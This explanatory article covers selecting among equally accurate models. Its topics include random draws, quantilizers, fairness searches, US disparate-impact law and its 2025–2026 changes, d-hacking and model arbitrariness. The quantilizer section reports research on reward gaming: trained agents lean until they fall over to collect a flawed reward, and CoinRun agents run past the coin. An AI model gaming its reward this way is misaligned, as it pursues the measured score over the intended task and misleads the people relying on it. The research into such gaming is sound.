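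Suppose five employers use near-optimal models, and half of all such models would wrongly reject a particular applicant. If the employers share one randomly chosen model, there is a 50% chance that all five reject her. If each employer draws its own model independently, the chance falls to 1 in 32, or about 3%. The expected number of wrongful rejections is 2.5 in both cases, and independent draws do not help an applicant whom every model rejects.

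The same is true of other harms. A random choice removes the ρσm term, so the expected harm is the average for the set. In the earlier table, that average is 2%, whereas the best of 100 candidates has an expected harm of 3% when ρ is 0.4 and 1% when ρ is −0.4. A developer who thinks the two correlations are equally likely should expect 2% from either method. Random choice is then better only if the developer cares more about avoiding 3% than about achieving 1%.

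The result also depends on which set of policies the developer draws from. Dai and colleagues found that a policy drawn uniformly from the largest possible set scores almost as low as the tolerance allows. If harm is one of the things that lower the score, that policy could be more harmful than one from an ordinary training run.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) shows when random choice helps an agent that sees false rewards in some states. An agent that always seeks the highest observed reward may go to one of those states. Choosing at random among many high-reward states works well if only a small fraction of states have false rewards. But if the false rewards occurred in random places, the agent would have no tendency to seek them out, and choosing at random would not help.

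### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper summarized in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, and ranks the actions by score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, with chances proportional to the actions' probabilities in the base distribution.

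This limits harm because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If D(a) is the base probability of action a, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability, and its cost C(a) is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,C(a).$$

The expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. The bound holds even for costs that nobody has measured or thought of. Taylor proved that quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

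A developer could apply this to whole policies by training 100 candidates that pass on the primary metric, ranking them by human-likeness and picking one of the top ten at random. In the normal example with ρ = 0.4, this would give about 70% of the measured gain from picking the top candidate, with harm of 2.7% instead of 3%. The guaranteed limit on harm is much higher, at 20%. The limit is more useful for rare disasters. If the base rate is one in a million, the limit is one in 100,000.

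Picking the best of n independently trained candidates has a similar guarantee. A policy can be selected only if it is among the candidates, so its probability of selection is at most n times the probability that a single training run produces it. When n is 100, the expected harm is at most 100 times the average across training runs. Directly optimizing the secondary objective has no such limit, because it can find policies that ordinary training would almost never produce.

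An anchor penalty does not provide this limit either. Suppose human drivers take a disastrous action one time in a billion in some situation, while a new policy takes it one time in 100 and otherwise behaves like the humans. The action is now 10 million times as likely, but the KL divergence from humans to policy is only about 0.01. A penalty on this divergence can therefore be small even when the policy is far more dangerous than the humans.

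Quantilizers have several weaknesses:

- **The base distribution:** Someone has to supply a distribution with acceptably low average harm. *Embedded Agency* notes that it is unclear where to find one, or how to estimate its expected error. Lowering q also seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until a sudden failure.
- **Repeated decisions:** MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If an agent makes three separate choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become 1,000 times as likely as in the base distribution. Choosing a whole policy once avoids this multiplication.
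- **Hidden benefits:** The bound assumes that unmeasured effects are costs. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that it fails when they can also be unlimited benefits. Large benefits and harms may cancel out in the base distribution, and selection may then keep the harms and lose the benefits.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, so an agent trained only on that reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the fully optimized agent on all three tasks.

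The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of the demonstrations. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, but larger values of q did not improve on it much. On the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing video pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, so it did not predict where they would work best. Carey's quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of demonstrations and could only approximate the intended distribution.

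Neither random choice nor quantilization removes a harm that is common in the base distribution. If almost every training run produces a policy with the same fault, as with the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin, a policy drawn at random from those runs will almost certainly have it.

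## How much fairness can be gained at nearly equal accuracy?

Choosing among near-optimal policies can also reduce a harm, provided the developer measures it. Fairness between groups is a well-studied case. A common measure is selection-rate disparity, the difference between groups in the share of people who receive the favorable decision. If a lender approves 300 of 500 men (60%) and 275 of 500 women (55%), the disparity is 5 percentage points.

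### Why accuracy does not settle the choice

*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) argues that accuracy alone can't justify using one model instead of another. Developers usually deploy the most accurate model they have found, but two models that are each wrong about 10% of people can disagree about as many as 20%, and their mistakes may fall on different groups. If one has a disparity of 10 points between groups and the other 3, a lender who uses the first can't justify the larger disparity by its accuracy, because the second is just as accurate.

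Disagreement between models can grow as accuracy rises, because gains in accuracy often come from more complex models, which vary more from one training run to the next. Black and colleagues prove that models become alike as they approach the best possible predictor, as long as outcomes are more predictable than coin tosses, but real models are far from that limit.

Some people lose a favorable decision when a lender switches to the fairer model. Black and colleagues cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that these people were never entitled to the first model, since it was only one of several equally good ones. Her argument also weakens the case for the fairer model's rejections, even if that model is the fairest available, because the lender can't tell a rejected applicant that accuracy required the result.

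A developer who wanted to disadvantage a group could use the same freedom to pick the model with the largest disparity among those with nearly equal accuracy, then defend the choice on accuracy. Removing a feature such as sex is a weak safeguard, because a model without it may make the same predictions from other features.

### Searching for the fairest decisions

Dai and colleagues worked out how to find the fairest list of yes-or-no decisions within the tolerance. Since changing one of N decisions costs |2p − 1|/N in expected accuracy, where p is that person's probability of a positive outcome, the search is a knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. Here the items are changes of decision, their weights are the costs in accuracy, and their values are the amounts by which they narrow the disparity:

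$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_i v_i\,\theta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i |2p_i-1|\,\theta_i\le N\varepsilon .$$

θᵢ is 1 if the decision about person i changes and 0 if it doesn't. In the group with the higher selection rate, only turning an approval into a rejection narrows the gap. In the other group, only turning a rejection into an approval does. Either change has a value vᵢ of 1 divided by the size of that person's group. The search stops early if the disparity reaches zero.

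Knapsack problems are NP-hard in general, but this one is easy because all the useful changes within a group have the same value. The best ones are therefore always those that lose the least accuracy, which are the least certain cases. The algorithm sorts each group by certainty. For each possible number of changes in one group, it uses the remaining tolerance for changes in the other, and it keeps the combination that narrows the gap most.

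In the lending example, suppose that 25 of the approved men have a repayment probability near 0.52. Rejecting one of them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.04 and the men's approval rate by 0.2 points. Rejecting all 25 closes the 5-point gap and adds one expected mistake in 1,000 decisions, which lowers accuracy by 0.1 points. If their repayment probability were 0.7, rejecting them would add ten expected mistakes and lower accuracy by a full point.

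The lender could instead approve 25 rejected women whose repayment probability is near 0.48. This closes the same gap and reduces accuracy by the same amount. Under the first option, the lender refuses loans to about 13 men who would have repaid, while under this one it lends to about 13 women who default. The lender can't choose between these harms by comparing accuracy or disparity, because both are the same under either option.

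Group size also affects whose decisions change. With 800 men and 200 women, changing the decision for one man moves the gap by 0.125 percentage points, while changing it for one woman moves the gap by 0.5. Closing a 5-point gap therefore takes 40 changes among men or 10 among women, so the search tends to change decisions in the smaller group.

Dai and colleagues also adapted the method to equalize error rates, such as the share of people with a positive outcome whom the model correctly identifies. How much a change reduces the disparity then varies from person to person, so the algorithm makes the changes that reduce it most per unit of accuracy lost. The resulting disparity is within roughly one person's contribution of the lowest possible.

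### Results on three datasets

Small tolerances were enough to remove the selection-rate disparity completely on two of the three datasets that Dai and colleagues tested:

| Dataset | Predicted outcome | Groups | People | Tolerance that removes the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | High credit risk | Women and men | 1,000 | About 0.4 points |
| Heritage Health | Days in hospital | Older and younger people | 184,308 | Less than 0.5 points |
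| Adult | Income over $50,000 | Women and men | 46,443 | Slightly over 2 points |

Adult probably needs a wider tolerance because its groups differ more to begin with. About 31% of the men and 11% of the women count as high earners.

On German Credit, removing the disparity changed the decisions for 11.6% of the women and 3.3% of the men, or roughly 36 women and 23 men. Since the algorithm makes only changes that reduce the disparity, the original disparity must have been about 15 percentage points. The 59 changes added about four expected mistakes, so in a typical changed case the likelier outcome had only about a 53% chance.

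Dai and colleagues worry that searching for more fairness at nearly equal accuracy can expose one group to more arbitrary decisions. On German Credit, though, all the women whose decisions changed moved from high risk to low risk, while all the men whose decisions changed moved from low risk to high risk.

Drawing models at random from the set reduced the disparity much less than the search did. On German Credit, with a tolerance of 2 points, picking the fairest of 40 random draws would reduce the disparity by about 46%, while the search removed all of it with a fifth of that tolerance. On Heritage Health, random draws reduced the disparity only slightly.

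Dataset size explains much of this difference. At a tolerance of 2 points, an average random draw changed 12% of the decisions on German Credit and 5% on Heritage Health. If those changes were independent, the standard deviation of the disparity across draws would be about 2 points on German Credit but only 0.1 on Heritage Health. Independent changes average out in a large dataset, which leaves a developer little variation to choose from when picking the fairest draw.

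On the Heritage Health dataset, Dai and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression models gave better results than randomly drawn lists of decisions. Developers who train and compare many models may therefore do better than the random draws suggest, although none of the alternatives matched the direct search.

### What the search assumes

The first assumption is that the developer knows each person's true probability. Dai and colleagues estimated these probabilities with logistic regression, then used the same estimates to calculate accuracy and disparity. Their conclusions held when they used a different kind of model. Still, if estimates near the cutoff are wrong, the loss of accuracy can be larger than calculated. If the 25 men in the example had a true repayment probability of 0.6, rejecting them would cause five extra mistakes instead of one.

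The search also puts no limit on the type of model. In practice this matters less than it seems, because the fairest list for selection rates amounts to a separate cutoff for each group. For example, a lender could use an existing scoring model and approve women above a probability of 0.5 and men above 0.53. The next section covers whether the gains last on new data.

The hardest assumption to meet may be that lenders can use group membership directly. With separate cutoffs, a man and a woman with the same repayment probability can receive different decisions. Black and colleagues note that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from considering sex or race in credit decisions. Legal scholars disagree about which ways of reducing disparity the Act allows. Training models without group information and comparing their disparities afterwards is less open to this objection, but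 it gives up some of the fairness gain.

### When outcomes are known only for some people

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. A model that is accurate on past borrowers may be inaccurate on the people the lender turned away, so the lender can't tell directly which models are near-optimal for all applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a way to search the set of near-optimal models despite this problem.

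The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, the lender's past approvals were unrelated to whether the applicant would repay. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, and a loan officer approves the 50 who seem more reliable in an interview. If 80% of those 50 repay and only 60% of the others would have, the true rate is 70%, but the method would estimate 80%. The problem matters most for applicants just below the cutoff, because the knapsack search would approve them first and the lender has seldom seen whether such people repay.

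Coston and colleagues applied the method to credit scoring at an Australian bank and to predicting reoffending. A developer can use it to replace an existing model with a fairer one, and an auditor can use it to check a model already in use. For reoffending, they calculated the range of disparities among models whose loss was within 1% of that of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. If a score has a larger disparity than other models with nearly the same loss, accuracy does not explain the excess.

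### Exact limits for small models

Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon Sets*, calculate the largest and smallest disparities among two types of model that people can read. Scoring systems add up whole-number points for each feature, and decision diagrams resemble decision trees whose branches can rejoin. For each type, a solver first finds the fewest mistakes any model can make on the training data. It then finds the largest and smallest disparities among models that stay under a size limit and within a tolerance of that minimum, and proves that no such model has a disparity outside this range.

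Coston and colleagues searched linear models using a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes. According to Langlade and colleagues, such substitutes make the set of near-optimal models look smaller than it is. Dai and colleagues' limits can instead be too generous for a given type of model, because there may be no model of that type that makes the decisions the limits require.

The following results are averages over five samples of 500 people from a Taiwanese dataset on credit card defaults. Numbers are negative when the model predicts default more often for women and positive when it does so more often for men.

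| Models allowed | Disparity within 1% (points) | Disparity within 20% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring systems, up to 15 coefficients | −16.0 to 5.9 | −23.6 to 13.7 |
| Scoring systems, up to 9 coefficients | No models | −17.6 to 5.3 |
| Decision diagrams, up to 7 nodes | −27.9 to 19.3 | −33.0 to 24.4 |
| Decision diagrams, up to 4 nodes | −27.2 to 18.1 | −31.2 to 21.5 |

The percentages are shares of the gap between the best model's error and the error of always predicting the most common outcome, not points of accuracy. If those errors were 14% and 22%, the 1% tolerance would be 0.08 points. In a sample of 500 people, one more error adds 0.2 points, so the set would contain only models that tie with the best one. Even with a tolerance this strict, decision diagrams can have disparities of more than 15 points in either direction. However, the models were fitted to small samples and measured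 on the same people, which probably widens the range.

Requiring simple models can remove the fairer options. With at most nine coefficients and a 10% tolerance, the average range was −12.4 to −0.9 points. Langlade and colleagues conclude that discrimination against women, measured by selection rates, is then inevitable on this dataset. This conclusion seems too strong because the upper limit had a standard deviation of 10.8 points across the five samples and was probably above zero in some of them.

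They also suggest that a company could use such limits in court. If the law required a very simple model and every accurate model of that size had a disparity, the company could argue that the disparity was unavoidable.

### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. The Supreme Court introduced the doctrine in 1971, in the employment case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Courts now usually follow three steps:

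1. The plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that an alternative would serve the same need with less disparity.

When the alternative is a model, researchers call it a less discriminatory algorithm. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that companies should have to search reasonably for one before deploying a model with a disparate impact. They see little sense in calling a model necessary if the company could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity. Developers already train and compare many models, so measuring disparity as well adds little cost. Plaintiffs usually lack the data, skills and access to search for alternatives themselves.

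The main counterargument concerns the burden of proof. In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) left it to plaintiffs to identify an alternative, partly so that neither side would have to prove a negative. A duty of reasonable search would address some of this concern, because a company would have to document its search rather than prove that no better model exists.

The law is also unclear about how large a loss of performance is acceptable. Some courts have required an alternative to be "equally effective", while some regulators have asked only for comparable performance. This question stopped a search for alternatives at Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart had voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white applicants,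 then looked for alternatives by trying different combinations of input features and training settings.

The monitor treated a model as equivalent to the original if its performance fell within the statistical uncertainty around the original's. Several models with smaller disparities qualified. Upstart declined to adopt the approach, replying that the monitor's alternative would unacceptably reduce accuracy. The two sides were in effect disagreeing about how much accuracy loss to tolerate. The process took most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

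Black and colleagues consider it lawful to compare finished models, which they distinguish from using group membership in decisions about individuals. They acknowledge, however, that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. Separate cutoffs like those from Dai and colleagues' search would be at least as open to legal challenge.

### The law in 2026

In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement (NCLC, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that ends the use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, with an effective date of July 21, 2026 (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The agency had already stopped using disparate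 impact in its supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

Courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. The rule also leaves state laws in place. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules and predicts lawsuits that could take years.

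Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, so the CFPB's change mainly affects products such as credit cards, car loans and personal loans, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act covers disparate impact, with safeguards against abusive claims, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) explains. On January 14, despite that title, HUD (2026) only proposed removing its regulations, and it still described the removal as a proposal in a later document. Removal would leave the standards to the courts but would not overturn the Supreme Court's decision.

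In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. An executive order can lead agencies to stop enforcing that law but can't repeal it. Black and colleagues had hoped that the CFPB, HUD and the federal employment regulator would establish the duty to search through rules and guidance. The changes since 2025 largely rule that out for now, so courts and states are more likely to establish such a duty.

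## Why do such fairness gains sometimes fail in use?

Dai and colleagues used a knapsack search to choose whose decisions to change, then calculated the remaining disparity on the same people. A lender needs a small disparity among future applicants, and a reduction among past applicants may not carry over to them. Even when it does, a smaller gap between groups can come with arbitrary or needlessly harsh decisions about individuals.

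### Perfect scores on two datasets

Suppose a rejected applicant sues a lender and offers the court an alternative model. The court can measure the alternative's accuracy on the lender's development data, because those data include repayment outcomes. It can measure disparity on the people who applied after the lender began using its own model, even without knowing who repaid, because disparity depends only on who gets approved.

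Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that high accuracy on development data and low disparity on later data prove very little. If no two applicants have identical records, there is always a rule with perfect accuracy on the first dataset and zero disparity on the second. The rule looks up each applicant and approves exactly those in the development data who repaid and everyone in the later data, so every group in the later data has an approval rate of 100%.

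No court would accept this rule, but banning lookup rules wouldn't solve the problem. A nearest-neighbor model, which gives each applicant the outcome of the most similar past applicant, is also perfectly accurate on its own training data, and so is a flexible enough neural network. Developers normally catch such memorizing by testing a model on held-out data, but in a lawsuit, the plaintiff may already have used all the available data to find the alternative, leaving none for an independent test.

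Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to compare projected performance, meaning how well each model can reasonably be expected to do on new people. An alternative would qualify if its projected accuracy is at least as high as the original's and its projected disparity is significantly lower. For two models of the same type, measured scores on representative data are usually a good enough projection. If a plaintiff offers a complex neural network in place of a simple logistic regression, the court should be more skeptical of its better scores, because complex models fit the quirks of a sample more easily. They leave such comparisons to case-by-case judgment, which makes their standard harder to apply than a formula.

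Courts would also have to decide which data to use. Two models may look equally fair during development, but data from later applicants may reveal that one has a smaller disparity. Those data can help the lender choose its next model, but they are a poor basis for blaming the lender's original choice, since the lender could not have seen the difference at the time.

### Gains that lasted and gains that did not

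Laufer and colleagues tested whether a simple search reduces disparity among new people. They split each of two datasets, Adult and German Credit, into training, evaluation and test data. For each type of model, they trained 10,000 versions that differed only in the random seed or in a random resampling of the training data. They drew 100 of these, picked the one with the smallest disparity on the evaluation data, and measured its disparity on the test data. They repeated this search 2,000 times.

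The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate. Utility increases with correct approvals and decreases with mistaken ones. An asterisk marks a change that had the same direction in at least 95% of the searches. The last column gives the share of searches in which the chosen model also had the smallest disparity on the test data.

| Dataset | Model | What varied | Disparity (points) | Utility (points) | Best on test data |
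|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Decision tree | Sample | −4.5* | −1.1 | 73% |
| Adult | Logistic regression | Sample | −1.7* | −1.9* | 64% |
| Adult | Random forest | Seed | −0.6* | +1.3* | 30% |
| Adult | Random forest | Sample | −1.0* | +1.2* | 37% |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Sample | −0.2 | −0.1 | 1.1% |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | Sample | −1.4 | −0.6 | 1.8% |
| German Credit | Random forest | Seed | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.4% |
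| German Credit | Random forest | Sample | −0.6 | +0.3 | 1.3% |

On the Adult dataset, every search reduced disparity on the test data, and for random forests (which combine many decision trees) utility improved as well. On German Credit, no search gave a reliable gain, and the evaluation scores identified the best of 100 candidates hardly more often than the 1% expected from a random pick. German Credit is a small dataset, and the models had very little disparity to begin with, unlike the decisions Dai and colleagues started from.

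The Adult result is good evidence that some gains last, though the 2,000 repetitions changed only the candidate models and tested them all on the same people.

Even on the Adult dataset, the random forest searches failed to select the best candidate about two-thirds of the time. Some scholars have suggested penalizing companies for rejecting a model that later proves less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues advise against this, because a company that searches in good faith will often reject such a model.

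### D-hacking

*D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) describes how a developer can end up with a model whose good fairness score holds only in the sample. The paper calls this discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A company may d-hack on purpose to satisfy a regulator, but a well-meaning developer can also do it by accident, through the winner's curse.

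In one study, researchers trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using a method that reduces the gap in approval rates between men and women. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had an average gap of 20.1 points, about twice that of any other type. But on its best split, its gap was 6.7 points, while those of the other three ranged from 8.4 to 12.8. A company that reported only this split could present the type with the largest average gap as the fairest.

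Logistic regression's disparity on German Credit also averaged 9.2 points across splits but was only 0.8 on its best split. The four model types' averages on that dataset were all between 8.1 and 9.2 points, so choosing the wrong type would have mattered much less than trusting the 0.8 figure.

Averaging over many splits reduces errors due to chance, but it doesn't help when the new applicants differ from the old ones. Black and colleagues also trained and tested models in Suffolk County, which includes the city of Boston, and then applied them to a more rural area nearby:

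| Model | Disparity in Suffolk County (points) | Disparity in rural area (points) | Accuracy in Suffolk County | Accuracy in rural area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6.8 | 12.1 | 89.0% | 90.1% |
| Logistic regression | 8.7 | 30.6 | 81.9% | 91.8% |
| Random forest | 1.0 | 5.9 | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Support vector machine | 1.1 | 2.7 | 91.3% | 92.9% |

Disparity and accuracy both rose for all four models, so a lender who monitored only accuracy would have thought the models had improved. The random forest looked slightly fairer than the support vector machine (a classifier that puts the widest possible margin between two classes) in the first area, but in the second it had more than twice the support vector machine's disparity.

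When the researchers moved income models from California to Tennessee, disparity again rose for all four types, by 2 to 8 points. But they cite earlier work on census data in which moving a model between states could make it more or less fair.

Most of the paper's remedies come from ordinary statistical practice. It recommends that developers test fairness on several splits and report confidence intervals, as they already do for accuracy. It also recommends that they record every analysis and register their testing plan in advance. US courts have long expected plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not due to chance, and the paper argues that companies claiming to be fair should meet a similar standard.

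A regulator could also stress-test the company's model on a hypothetical population that the company has not seen. The regulator would need to change the test regularly, because developers who receive enough scores from a hidden test can gradually fit their models to it.

Someone who wants an unfair model to look fair can also select a favorable metric or a favorable explanation of its decisions.

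### When has a company searched enough?

A company looking for a fairer model can always train another. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory rule is NP-hard in general, even for a company that knows everything about the population. But with that knowledge, the company can use an efficient method to get as close to the best rule as it wants. Real companies know much less, and many would search for a fairer model by retraining.

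In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026, first released December 2025) present a rule for when to stop training more models. The company first chooses a threshold γ, the smallest expected improvement that would justify training another model. If another model costs $10 and the company values each point of disparity removed at $100, then γ is 0.1 points.

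The search then works as follows:

1. Train a model with a fixed random procedure, and discard it if its accuracy is too low.
2. Find the lowest disparity measured so far, u.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next model will have a lower disparity.
4. Multiply this limit by u, since the next model can't improve disparity by more than u.
5. Stop if the result is below γ. Otherwise, train another model.

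After t acceptable models (for t of at least 2), the limit in step 3 is

$$\bar p_t=1-\left(\frac{t-1}{\delta}+1\right)^{-1/(t-1)},$$

where δ is the risk of error that the company accepts. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected improvement from one more model is no greater than γ when the search stops. This holds even though the company looks at the results after every model and uses them to decide whether to continue. An ordinary confidence limit would not remain valid under such repeated checks.

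The limit is conservative. Before any training, each of the first t + 1 models is equally likely to be the best, so the average chance that the last one beats all the others is 1/(t + 1). The table compares this average with the limit when δ is 5%.

| Models trained | Average chance of improvement | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 44% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 11% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

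For example, if the lowest disparity stays at 5 points and γ is 0.1, the search stops after about 450 models. Using the average chance instead would stop the search after about 50, but without the guarantee.

The guarantee depends on two main assumptions. The first is that the models are independent draws from the same procedure, so the company can't use what it learns from early models to improve later ones. The second is about measurement error. The company measures disparity on a limited sample, so the lowest measured figure is probably too low, and Hays and colleagues assume that this error doesn't shrink as the search finds lower figures.

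They tested the rule on data about income, employment and mortgages, with three types of model. To know the true answers, they treated each full dataset as the population and drew samples of 3,000 people from it. For each combination of dataset and model type, they used 45 samples and trained 5,000 models on each.

In every case, the true expected gain fell to hundredths of a percent per additional model after about 60 models, and in several cases it became very small after fewer than ten. The stopping rule generally trained tens of models more than necessary, and did worse with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. A more elaborate version that estimates the likely size of the next improvement did no better.

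Training each model cost roughly $0.00004 in these tests. Commercial credit models may use hundreds of thousands or millions of records, so each one costs more to train. Hays and colleagues also expect larger training sets to make models more alike, which would reduce the benefit of retraining. They present their figures as an illustration, not a forecast for industry.

The stopping rule shows only that more retraining with the same procedure is unlikely to help much. Different input features or a different type of model might still reduce disparity. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing families of models early in development as a practical minimum for companies with limited resources. A company could do this first and then apply the rule within the most promising family.

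### Sharing out scarce places

Many decisions involve a fixed number of places, such as jobs or beds in a clinic. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses its title phrase to mean that there are many ways to fill the places with equal or nearly equal utility, where utility is the share of places that go to qualified people. If 25 qualified people apply for 10 jobs, there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 of them, each with a utility of 100%.

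The number of equally good choices can be even larger when some places go to unqualified people. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are qualified, and a company fills 25 places with 21 qualified people and 4 unqualified ones. It can do this in about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways.

A search among near-optimal models may find very few of these choices. To test this, Jain and colleagues used a partly synthetic version of patient records from a large US hospital to simulate a care program choosing among 1,000 patients. A patient counted as qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year. They varied this number and the number of places in the program, and ran 250 simulations for each combination.

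The near-optimal models came from four methods: using different input features, resampling the training data, shuffling the order of the data, and directly adjusting a network's weights. For each model, the places went to the patients with the highest predicted chance of being qualified. The results below are for 250 places and 1,000 patients, about 320 of whom were qualified.

Different models often selected the same patients. Adjusting the weights gave 999 models but only 54 distinct lists of patients. Resampling the training data gave 997 models, each with a different list.

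The researchers then checked whether Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get a place. They divided the average number of chronic illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected White patients. A ratio above 1 suggests discrimination against Black patients. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 1.12. A reference list with the same utility, which favored the sickest patients, had a ratio of 0.86.

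That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because making the reference list requires knowing who will qualify the following year. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that such choices may be hard to find with the information available, and argue that the gap should encourage decision-makers to collect better data. They also found that all the near-optimal models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, so choosing among these models can't remove that fault.

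Using different models in different hospitals would not have helped some patients either. Depending on the method, 10 to 30% of the qualified patients were on none of the models' lists. With 250 places and a utility of about 88%, any single list leaves out roughly 32% of the qualified patients, so under the methods near 30%, almost all the qualified patients left out by one model were left out by all of them.

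Across all settings with 250 or 500 places, two lists from the same method gave a patient the same outcome 92 to 99% of the time, compared with about 75% for two random lists of equal utility.

Jain and colleagues suggest a partial lottery in which three quarters of the places go to the patients with the highest scores. A weighted lottery assigns the rest among the patients with the next-highest scores, with twice as many patients in the lottery as places left. This reduced utility by about 1 point with 250 places and up to 2 points with 500.

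The benefits were modest with 250 places. The lowest illness ratio was 1.11 instead of 1.12, and two lists agreed about 94% of the time instead of 95%. The lottery added more variety with 500 places, where agreement fell to 89%, compared with at least 94% for the near-optimal models.

### Whose decisions change

As in the lending example, a developer can often close the same gap by either rejecting more men or accepting more women. Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, point out that this choice also affects how many people are accepted overall. In their small example, the model that rejects one more man accepts a third of all applicants, while the model that accepts one more woman accepts two thirds.

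One study measured how often models with similar scores affect different people. It applied several standard bias-reduction methods to five datasets and tuned them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. For each dataset, it divided the number of people whose decision every method changed by the number whose decision at least one method changed. This overlap was always below 9%, and on one credit dataset it was below 2% for methods that equalize selection rates.

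The overlap is low partly because the methods changed very different numbers of decisions. On that credit dataset, one method changed about 0.4% of decisions on average and another about 18%, so the overlap could hardly have exceeded 2% regardless of whom they affected. On Adult, the numbers of changes were much closer, and the methods did affect different people.

Chance also affects whose decision changes. One method changed an average of 18.9% of decisions on the Adult dataset per run, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs. Another method had no randomness and changed the same 11.2% every time. This avoids arbitrary differences between runs, but choosing that method over another may still be arbitrary.

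Krco and colleagues recommend reporting how many decisions a method changes, in which direction, and for whom. They also recommend checking who still faces unfair treatment. For example, reducing a gap between men and women may not help older women.

### Fair groups and arbitrary individuals

Fairness methods can also make decisions about individuals less predictable. In *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (2023), Long, Hsu and colleagues trained models to predict students' performance, changing only the random seed. The models mostly agreed about each student. After a method was applied to equalize error rates between groups, they still agreed about roughly half of the students, but split almost evenly on 20%.

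The usual scores would not reveal this problem. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, fairness methods reduced the gap in error rates between racial groups from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But some of these methods made predictions for many students much less consistent across random seeds. Another method produced models that agreed on the predictions for 90% of students, so the problem is avoidable.

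A fairness requirement can increase disagreement among the best models, even though it rules some models out. Long and colleagues give an example in which people are classified by whether a single number is above a cutoff. Without a fairness requirement, there is one best cutoff, and it has a disparity of 0.15. If the developer allows a disparity of at most 0.10, that cutoff is no longer acceptable, and two others tie for best. People whose numbers fall between these two cutoffs get different decisions depending on which one the developer happens to choose.

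In the worst case, perfect group fairness does not protect individuals from arbitrary decisions at all. Ten models could each be wrong about a different tenth of the population, with the same error rate in every group. Every model would then be 90% accurate for every group, but each person would get a wrong decision from exactly one of the ten. Long and colleagues prove that such sets can exist at any error rate up to 50%, given enough models.

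Their remedy is to average the scores of many models. They prove that the chance of a large difference between two such averages falls exponentially as the number of models grows. In experiments with random forests, averaging 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on another education dataset reduced the variation to the level of the original models. Disparity stayed low, although they do not prove that averaging always preserves fairness.

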